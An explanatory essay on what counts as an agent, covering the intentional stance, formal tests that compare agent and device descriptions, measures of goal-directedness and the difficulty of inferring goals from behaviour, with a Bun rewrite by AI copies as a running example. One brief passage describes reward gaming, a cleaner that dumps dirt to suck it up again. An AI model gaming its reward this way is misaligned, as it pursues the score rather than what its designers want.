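# What makes something an agent: choosing its own goals or acting as if it has goals

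## What are people disagreeing about when they ask whether something is an agent?

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists all use the word, but they agree on little beyond this definition. Most of the disagreement is about goals. Some people count a system as an agent if goals explain its behaviour well, wherever the goals came from. Others require that the system set its own goals, or that the goals matter to the system itself. The question is old in philosophy, and it has become practical now that companies sell software as "AI agents".

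In 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, for much of the work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he set up four groups of sixteen copies of the model and waited about two days while they rewrote 535,496 lines of code. Nothing compiled at first, so he had the model fix some 1,600 compiler errors, which took about twelve more hours.

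Two people could accept every fact in this story and still disagree about whether the software was an agent. One would point out that the copies worked towards an outcome for two days and wrote the code themselves, and the other that the rewrite was Sumner's idea.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and his job is far from typical. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, lasted about 45 seconds, and even in early January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. But ordinary use also shows a split between a person who sets the task and software that carries it out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made on average about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution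 decisions. These figures are rough because a model classified the decisions, using the company's own data. "Planning" also includes deciding which approach to use and what counts as finished, so the software didn't necessarily choose 30% of the goals.

### Goals, policies and utility functions

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at, or that an observer can describe it as directed at. People disagree about whether such a description is enough for the system to have a goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one that it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Clearing the 1,600 compiler errors was a subgoal of getting a working Rust version of Bun, which for Sumner was presumably a subgoal of something else, such as having a better product.

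A policy is the rule that determines what a system does next from what it has observed. Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives the example of a toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its policy is to suck if its current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. In general, a policy is a function f: P* → A, where P* is the set of possible observation histories and A is the set of available actions. One could write it as an enormous table with a row for each history. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a probabilistic version, π(y | h), which gives the probability that the system takes action y after history h.

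A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers, or that an observer takes it to prefer. It can express more than a goal can. A taxi that reaches the airport has met its goal whether the trip took twenty minutes or two hours, but a utility function can score the quick trip higher and subtract points for danger or cost. When the function gives a number at each step, people usually call it a reward function. The toy cleaner might earn one point for each clean square at each step. If the designer instead rewarded it for the amount of dirt it sucked up, the best policy would be to dump the dirt back on the floor and suck it up again. So the function a designer writes can reward something other than what the designer wants.

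Under the first scoring rule, and with a few assumptions (for instance, that clean squares stay clean), no policy does better than the cleaner's one-line rule. Yet nothing in its program mentions points or clean floors. A utility function can therefore describe a system's behavior without being part of the system. To call something an as-if agent is to say that one can describe it as if it had goals and beliefs, without claiming anything about what is inside it.

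### An engineer's sense and a philosopher's sense

Russell and Norvig define an agent broadly, as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through actuators, the parts a system uses to change things. A thermostat fits this definition because its thermometer is a sensor and its heating switch is an actuator. Its policy is a single rule, to turn on the heating when the temperature is below the set level. The definition doesn't require learning, choice or even a goal. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a revision of the book's lecture slides, lists thermostats alongside humans, robots and "softbots" (software robots).

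Russell and Norvig acknowledge that one could view even a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when it receives 2 + 2, but they remark that this would hardly help anybody understand calculators. They intend the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. They are interested in how well an agent does, which requires a standard of success, and the designer normally picks that standard. In a system that learns, they place the standard outside the agent so that the agent can't adjust it to suit its own behaviour. They call a system autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it has perceived rather than on what its designer built in, so a machine could be highly autonomous in this technical sense without ever picking a goal.

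Some recent definitions in computing are narrower. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the word for persistent, goal-directed computation that works out what to do as it goes, with limited resources, in an environment that isn't fully specified. Anthropic's definition is closer to the textbook one and covers any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages, though Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition.

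Philosophers usually mean something else by "agent", as *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns software engineers. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes an agent in the philosophical sense as a system that things can be *up to*. An electric door and a person both interact with their surroundings, but only the person has a real say in how. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, though not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover does impressive things by itself, but on their account people have prescribed whether and how it explores.

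Steward (2014), in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, explains a similar idea through causes. A brick can break a window, but only because of earlier events, such as somebody throwing it. Earlier events also influence an agent, but the agent turns that influence into a particular action and so settles what happens. Steward means this account to cover a wide range of animals, as well as things done from habit without any decision. She also concludes that agency is impossible in a fully deterministic world, a conclusion many philosophers reject. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Do Animals Have Free Will?* describes the contrast in terms of powers. Oxygen and water have the power to rust iron, but they can't refrain from rusting it, so they never exert that power in the way an agent does.

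Other writers require much more of an agent than Steward does. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) is concerned with deliberation, meaning modelling the world, comparing the outcomes of alternative actions, and selecting the one that best advances one's goals. It sets aside the "broad and metaphorical sense" in which a thermostat or a cell is agent-like.

Another meaning, which causes trouble with software in particular, comes from law, where an agent is somebody who acts on behalf of somebody else, as an estate agent does for a seller. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, consider this legal doctrine a valuable framework for analysing AI agents. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) uses the term "agent-for" for a system that serves a purpose meaningful to somebody else rather than goals of its own. Sumner's coding assistants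 were working for Sumner in this sense, but that leaves open whether they decided anything themselves.

### Four answers

There are many definitions of an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven before adding its own, and the list in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) includes a sense of ownership over one's decisions and the ability to model one's own activity. Four answers to the question of what makes something an agent differ mainly in what they require of goals.

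- A system is an agent if its goals predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system in this way, by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, is the intentional stance. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, has a version that comes in degrees: the more agentic a being is, the better its goals predict its actions.
- A system is an agent if it would act differently were its actions to have different effects, provided that it could learn of the change. This is counterfactual adaptation, the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price.
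- A system is an agent if its goals serve its self-maintenance, the activity by which it keeps itself in existence, as a living cell does. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises a related account of "minimal agency" from 2009. It requires that the system be distinct from its environment, that it can start interactions independently, and that its behaviour follow some norm or goal. On the self-maintenance view the norm comes from the system's own need to survive.
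- A system is an agent only if it sets its own goals. The capacity to generate goals, or to adopt them for reasons of one's own, is goal autonomy. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents this as the typical view among philosophers, and adds that an agent must have deliberated about its intentions before it acts on them.

### Having a goal, getting it and changing it

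People often treat three questions as one: whether a system has goals, where those goals came from, and whether the system can change them. Answering one doesn't settle the others. A woman may have become a doctor because her parents wanted it, and she can still give up medicine at forty. A thermostat's target temperature also came from someone else, but the thermostat can't change it, so a person has to turn the dial again. Someone who thinks a thermostat has no goals can still accept this description of it.

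*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) separates the question of whether something has goals from the question of where those goals come from. It requires an agent to work in the service of defined objectives, "whether externally specified or internally generated", though it also calls for goals that adapt to the environment. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* separates the two questions less clearly. It observes that an AI system's goals come from outside, and soon afterwards reports that for most philosophers such systems have "no real goals". Much of the dispute is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

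A single system's goals can come from several sources. With a coding assistant, the user supplies the task, the developer's training shaped how the model responds to tasks, and the model comes up with subgoals as it works. Goals can also change partway through. Orseau and colleagues still count a system as an agent if it switches goals, as long as it does so rarely. They judge from behaviour alone, so the cause of the switch doesn't matter to them. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, people interrupted about 5% of the time to change the requirements mid-task, which means that the user changed the goal rather than the assistant.

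### Seven cases

Seven cases are enough to show most of the differences between definitions. The goals in the table are those an observer might name, whether or not the system really has them.

| Case | What it does | Goal an observer might name | Where that goal would have come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling rock | Follows the path that gravity and its starting speed dictate | Reaching the ground | Nowhere obvious |
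| Thermostat | Switches the heating on and off | A room near the set temperature | Its designer and the person at the dial |
| Trained game-playing program | Picks a move for each position | Winning | The training that its designers arranged |
| Bacterium | Swims towards food, repairs itself, divides | Staying alive | Evolution |
| Cat | Hunts, sleeps, pushes glasses off tables | Food, warmth, amusement | Evolution and its own experience |
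| Person | Acts from habit, deliberates, has second thoughts | Anything from lunch to a career | Evolution, upbringing, other people, reflection |
| Language-model agent | Uses tools, step after step, on a task | Finishing the task | The user's instruction and the model's training |

Kenton and colleagues imagine a variant of the rock example in which the rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, so it stops the water very well.

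Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo's policy network as their game-playing program. AlphaGo is DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and its policy network maps a board position directly to a move. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. It matters in this example that the network is already trained, so the numbers that make it up no longer change.

Biologists disagree about whether a bacterium is an agent. According to a paper on biological agency from the John Templeton Foundation (2023), the predominant tendency in modern biology is to regard cells and bacteria as sophisticated machines and to deny any need to invoke agency. The paper questions why purpose should be accepted in people but not in simpler organisms.

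A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, and often a memory, to carry out tasks with many steps. The programmer Simon Willison, in a definition Anthropic quotes, describes it as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Like the Go network's, the model's numbers usually stay fixed while it works. But unlike the Go network, which only plays Go, a language-model agent takes its task in words and can work on things as different as a compiler error and a tax return.

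## Is a system an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does?

Dennett (1971) introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a person playing chess against a computer. To predict the computer's next move, the player can choose from three strategies, which Dennett calls stances.

A player using the physical stance predicts the machine's move by taking its physical state, applying the laws of nature, and following the energy through the circuits. This would work in principle, but a computer has too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a machine won't respond because it has water in it.

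From the design stance, the player ignores the physics, assumes every part does its job, and works through the program's instructions. People routinely do the same with household objects. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

A chess player who takes the intentional stance toward a machine works out its best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the machine has, and expects the machine to make it. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so a human opponent had little choice but to treat them like a clever person.

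The more convenient stances need more assumptions, so their predictions can fail in more ways. A design-stance prediction fails if the computer is faulty. An intentional-stance prediction also fails if the computer works as designed but plays badly, for instance because its programmer overlooked a type of attack. The same person might use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

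Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He adds that this works for chess computers regardless of what they are made of, where they came from or whether they are conscious. So on this account it doesn't matter that a programmer gave the computer the aim of winning. In 1971 he was careful to say only that one can ascribe beliefs and desires to the computer, not that it really has them, but he gave up this caution ten years later.

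### How an intentional-stance prediction works

*True Believers* breaks the prediction into steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to ascribe to a system all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone in a lecture room will know roughly who else is there, but probably not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from a trusted friend. One ascribes desires by starting with basic ones like survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adding desires for whatever the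 system believes is a good means to them. One assumes at first that the system is perfectly rational, and lowers that estimate when it acts irrationally.

A mouse sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing anything about its brain or training. In Dennett's terms, the observer has attributed to the mouse beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and stay alive.

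The predictions are often coarse. Nobody can use the stance to predict a trader's exact orders, but they might be confident that she won't buy shares in utilities today. A typical chess position has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, so the stance narrows the options a great deal even when it can't identify a single move.

According to Dennett, the method works on people and animals because evolution has designed them to believe and want roughly what they ought to, and on a thermostat because an engineer designed it well. The origin of a goal matters in his account because knowing that a creature evolved, or that somebody built a machine to heat a room, helps an observer guess what the goal is.

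### From the lectern to the thermostat

If prediction is the test, it is hard to find anything that fails it. Dennett applies the stance to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and to lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground. He then applies it to the lectern in front of him, supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, so the stance correctly predicts what the lectern does.

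Dennett doesn't count a lectern as an agent, because treating it as one doesn't help an observer predict anything new. Everybody knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and Dennett made up beliefs and desires to fit. The test therefore requires that attributing goals to a system improves predictions of what it does. Almost anything could pass if the goals only had to match its behaviour.

A thermostat barely passes this test. One could credit it with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and even fewer desires. Even this is generous, since a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism connected to a water tank would regulate the water level just as well, and its "belief" that the room was too cold would become a "belief" that the tank was too empty.

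Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to imagine the device doing any job other than heating rooms, and more natural to say that its beliefs are about heat and this particular room. Dennett sees no moment at which it turns from a mere mechanism into a real believer, and he considers the differences between a thermostat and a person to be very large differences of degree.

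This leads to his most controversial claim, that "all there is to being a true believer" is being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. On this view, really believing something just means that the belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of one's behaviour. He thinks the task of separating systems that really have beliefs and desires from those that merely behave as if they had them would never end unless somebody settled it by decree. He is writing about belief, but the claim extends easily to agency, because taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent. If he is right, a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well enough.

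*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* accepts most of this view but proposes a "unity condition" that would exclude the thermostat. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else. They are united by the animal wanting food and doing what it thinks will provide some. A thermostat seems to fail the condition because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. This is a better reason to exclude it than a feeling that thermostats are too stupid to want things. But the condition doesn't support the view that an agent must choose its goals, since the animal meets it however it came to want food.

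### Why this wouldn't make agency a fiction

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict people atom by atom. These Martians have no use for the intentional stance, so it might seem that people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view, and that beliefs exist only for less capable observers.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or somebody else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't know this wouldn't have understood what they had seen.

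He also imagines a contest in which a human and a Martian both overhear Mrs Gardner on the phone. It seems her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and will pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the car's path through every junction, and can't understand how the human managed without this information. Dennett concludes that the observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success or failure is a matter of fact.

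Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account of what the Martians miss. He prints a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule takes far fewer, and if a few dots are wrong, one can add a list of exceptions. The list grows with the number of errors, until sending the rule and the list takes at least as many bits as sending every dot. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anybody has found that description.

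Ascribing goals to a system is a way of compressing its behaviour into a shorter description. Dennett's best example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about each cell's neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of these cells, and such a computer could play chess. Predicting its next move from the rule would require working out the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could instead look for a good move and predict that one. The prediction might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break it, but it would take far less work.

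Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but engineers who ignore it build things that fall over. Similarly, a belief needn't match any particular structure in the brain. Whether it does is a separate question for science, and Dennett criticises the philosopher Jerry Fodor for making the reality of beliefs depend on the answer. He also denies that anything that predicts this well could play no causal role. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people there can read it, whatever the colour of the letters. Astrology also has plenty of patterns, but people get rich only by selling them, not by using them to make predictions.

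Dennett's realism has a limit, because he thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of two accounts describes someone's real beliefs. Brown and Jones might each have a detailed account of what their friend Ella believes and wants. Both accounts might predict her behaviour well over the years but disagree on particular occasions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each man can put his wrong predictions down to noise. The accounts would then describe two real patterns in the same behaviour. This seems a bigger concession about goals than about agency, because Ella would be an agent on either account, but there might be no single answer to what she was trying to do.

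### Agents and devices

Dennett never says how to measure whether the intentional stance predicts better than the other stances. Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and ask whether a system is easier to describe as a device, which corresponds to the physical stance, or as an agent, which corresponds to the intentional stance. A device is a rule that maps what has happened so far directly to the next output. An agent is a utility function together with a policy that nearly always takes the best action according to that function.

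They begin with three informal cases. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network is clearly better described as an agent. Described as a device, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and gives an opponent a lot of information.

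An observer usually doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, so the calculation averages over many of them. Write x for everything the system has observed and y for everything it has done. Then

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

is the device mixture, where d(y | x) is the probability that device d would have behaved this way and w_d is the weight that the observer gives to d in advance. The agent mixture is

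M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x),

where π_u is the nearly optimal policy for the utility function u. Each set of weights adds up to 1. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a yellow triangle in a small grid world with walls and four balloons: red, green, blue and magenta. The triangle can move up, down, left or right. A device in this world responds only to its last move and the type of cell in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations, and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The device mixture in effect learns which moves the triangle tends to make in each situation. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move there every time, the probability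 of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

The agent mixture has just four goals, one for each balloon, and each has a weight of 1/4. For each goal, a planner works out the best moves from every square. The policy takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so that it can recognise clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. Suppose that the triangle takes 20 steps and each is the only best move towards the red balloon. The red goal then gives the whole path a probability of 1/21, and after multiplying by its weight this is 1/84. Somebody guessing the moves at random would have had about one chance in a trillion. (If two moves are equally good, the policy splits the probability between them, so paths across open ground get lower figures.)

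The probabilities are tiny, so the results are negative log likelihoods (minus the natural logarithm of the probability). Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
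| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

For the magenta balloon, the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.999. The result is reversed for running in circles, because a few habits account for the whole path and none of the four goals does. The agent mixture predicts this path worse than random guessing does. It scores 37.48, while guessing each of the 25 moves at random would score 25 × ln 4, or about 34.7.

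The slow route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect route to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The path is also longer, so it provides more evidence. The odds therefore measure how sure an observer should be that the triangle has one of these goals, not how well it reaches them.

The random path shows a weakness in the set-up. Pure guessing would score about 138.6, which beats both mixtures, but the observer has to choose between agent and device and so ends up 92% confident that the triangle is a device. "Device" can therefore mean little more than "none of these four goals". The calculation also favoured a device for a path that followed the walls, although an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid them. A rule like "turn right at a wall" covers that behaviour,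 and avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals.

The weights matter too, and they are hard to choose neutrally. One option is to halve a device's weight for every extra bit in its description. But then somebody with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device by writing a program that contains a planner and a goal. The only added penalty would be for the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalizing devices for computing time. This risks making everything look like an agent, because agents aren't penalized for the time they spend planning, so they suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals to compensate.

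They accept that the result is relative to the observer, and call it a subjective probability. This departs from Dennett, who thought it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He could point out that once the weights are fixed, anybody who does the calculation will get the same answer. But the Martians wouldn't use the same weights as people, and they couldn't learn from the formula that they are missing something.

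### When the goal changes

In another run, the triangle starts towards one balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one instead. A single goal explains this path badly. The agent mixture scores 92.1 and the device mixture 64.5, so an observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would be nearly certain that the triangle was a device.

Orseau and colleagues then let the agent's goal change. At step t there is a 1/(t + 1) chance that the agent drops its current goal for another, so switches become less likely over time. With this change, the agent mixture scores 30.3 and beats the device mixture by about 34. The odds go from roughly a trillion to one in favor of a device to several hundred trillion to one in favor of an agent, although the triangle has made the same moves.

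The calculation records that the goal changed and can track which balloon the triangle is probably heading for at each step, but it doesn't show why the goal changed. A person who changes their mind about going to the shops and walks to the park instead would leave the same kind of trace as a robot whose owner had typed in a new destination. In the grid world, the experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so the experimenter may be the only one who decided to go for the green balloon.

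This is a decisive gap for people who think an agent must set its own goals. They would want to know where the switch came from, and no further footage of the triangle would show that. It isn't a gap for Dennett, because his test doesn't consider where goals come from.

Whether a system's goal has changed can also depend on how the observer describes the system. If somebody turns up a thermostat from 18 to 21 degrees, one could say that its goal has changed. One could also count the dial as one of the thermostat's inputs, and say that its goal was always to keep the room at whatever temperature the dial shows. The same choice comes up when a user changes the requirements halfway through a coding assistant's task.

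### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

A probability of 0.5 in the grid world means that the observer can't tell whether the triangle is an agent, not that the triangle is half an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how strongly a system is directed at a goal. They also start from Dennett, and count a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it optimises that function.

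Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. How goal-directed is it towards cheese?

The first thing they need is a prediction of how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave, and it can't be that the mouse always gets the cheese, since then only perfect agents would count. So they consider every level of success that a mouse could have, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing the most random one avoids building in any further assumptions about the mouse. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, so they call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.) With a utility U of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, these policies all have the form

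π_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s)),

where s is the position of the cheese, d is the direction the mouse takes, and the sum runs over both directions d′. The number β says how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more and more reliably.

MEG is the average log probability that the best of these policies gives to what the mouse does, minus the score for guessing at random. For this mouse the best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts that it will go towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two directions scores ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that chose by tossing a coin would score 0.

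So the mouse that finds the cheese four times out of five gets little more than a quarter of the maximum. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the full 0.69, because a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent behaviour is unlikely to be an accident, though they mention that one could make such scores negative. Doubling the points for cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same policy. A system always scores 0 for outcomes it can't affect.

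MEG compares the goal with random guessing, not with the best mechanical rule, which favors simple machines. Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and a thermostat always turns the heating on or off correctly. By the same arithmetic, it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. But Orseau and colleagues found the thermostat to be a borderline case, because a simple rule described it just as well as a goal did.

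The maximum also grows with the number of decisions, so a score means little without knowing the size of the task. In a small grid world with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell towards 0 as they made a policy more random, as it should. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for reaching the target fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is trying. But the score stayed high when they let an algorithm search for whichever utility function best predicted the policy, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

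They also prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it will score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, a student who cares only about getting a degree, and can get it only by passing an exam, will score at least as high for passing the exam as for getting the degree. This helps anyone trying to detect a system's goals, because they needn't wait years for the later outcome. But in such cases the measure can't distinguish a subgoal from a final goal, which the system wants for its own sake.

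Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe cases where the score can't distinguish a mouse that is pursuing a goal from one that isn't. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse desperately looking for some and a mouse wandering about both score 0. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so trying to reach it and not trying look the same. These cases are less damaging than they seem, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. Someone watching a mouse next to a black hole would also have little evidence of what it wanted.

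Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice is more of a problem for the measure. If both mice are after the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects from it. The measure assumes that nothing around the agent is making plans too, and they argue that without this assumption the calculation quickly becomes intractable. But many language-model agents work alongside people and other agents, as the copies that rewrote Bun did. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and is therefore not objective. Dennett could accept that it shows only this and still call it objective, because he thinks how well a description fits is a fact about the world.

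A low score is also ambiguous. The mouse that misses the cheese one time in five may not care much about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing how well a model does with how well it could have done by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means it did everything it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. One task is to build towers of a certain height out of blocks, which requires measuring the blocks. A model that measures badly will get some towers wrong, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), this kind of goal-directedness turned out to be distinct from performance and carried over from one task to another. The model was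 told how tall to make the tower, so a score of 1 shows full commitment to a goal that somebody else supplied.

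## Can behaviour show that a system has a goal, and which goal it has?

Orseau and colleagues tested their triangle against a list of four possible goals, but someone watching an unfamiliar system has no such list. Almost any behaviour would serve a huge number of goals, so it is hard to tell from behaviour which goal a system has, or whether it has one.

Suppose that a program steers a toy robot in a corridor five squares long. At each step the robot turns left or right and moves one square that way, unless a wall stops it. The program always turns left. If the robot starts in the middle, it reaches the square by the left wall after two steps and stays there. Here is how the program does over ten steps on three reward functions:

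| Reward function | What the program earns | The most any program could earn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero, whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point for each left turn | 10 | 10 |
| 1 point for each step that ends by the left wall | 9 | 9 |

The program is optimal for all three. The first is the least informative, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns any points. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, say that treating something as an agent with a constant utility function never leads to a false prediction, but never to an informative one either.

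The other two goals would lead to different behaviour in a different corridor. If there were an obstacle on the robot's left and a passage from the right-hand end round to the left wall, a perfect wall-seeker would turn right. The program will turn left and bump into the obstacle, so it isn't a perfect wall-seeker. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) say in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observers can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching a perfectly rational system in enough different environments. Some differences will remain, such as whether every reward is twice as large, but these don't affect what the system prefers.

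But the program might want to reach the wall and simply be bad at finding its way. Building more corridors won't rule this out.

### Wanting the opposite and always failing

Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of a system's behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, a rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy, and it contains all of the system's skill, laziness and bias. An observer sees only the policy that they produce together, π = p(R). To show that more watching wouldn't help, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action. Many pairs still fit. For the left-turning program, they include:

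- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that turns left whatever the reward is;
- a reward of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The last pair describes a program that dislikes turning left and always does what it dislikes most. One can construct the same three pairs for any policy by replacing "turning left" with "doing what the policy does".

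Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the right pair. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. Any planner and reward that together fit the policy contain enough information to reproduce it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs above need little more than the policy and a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length.

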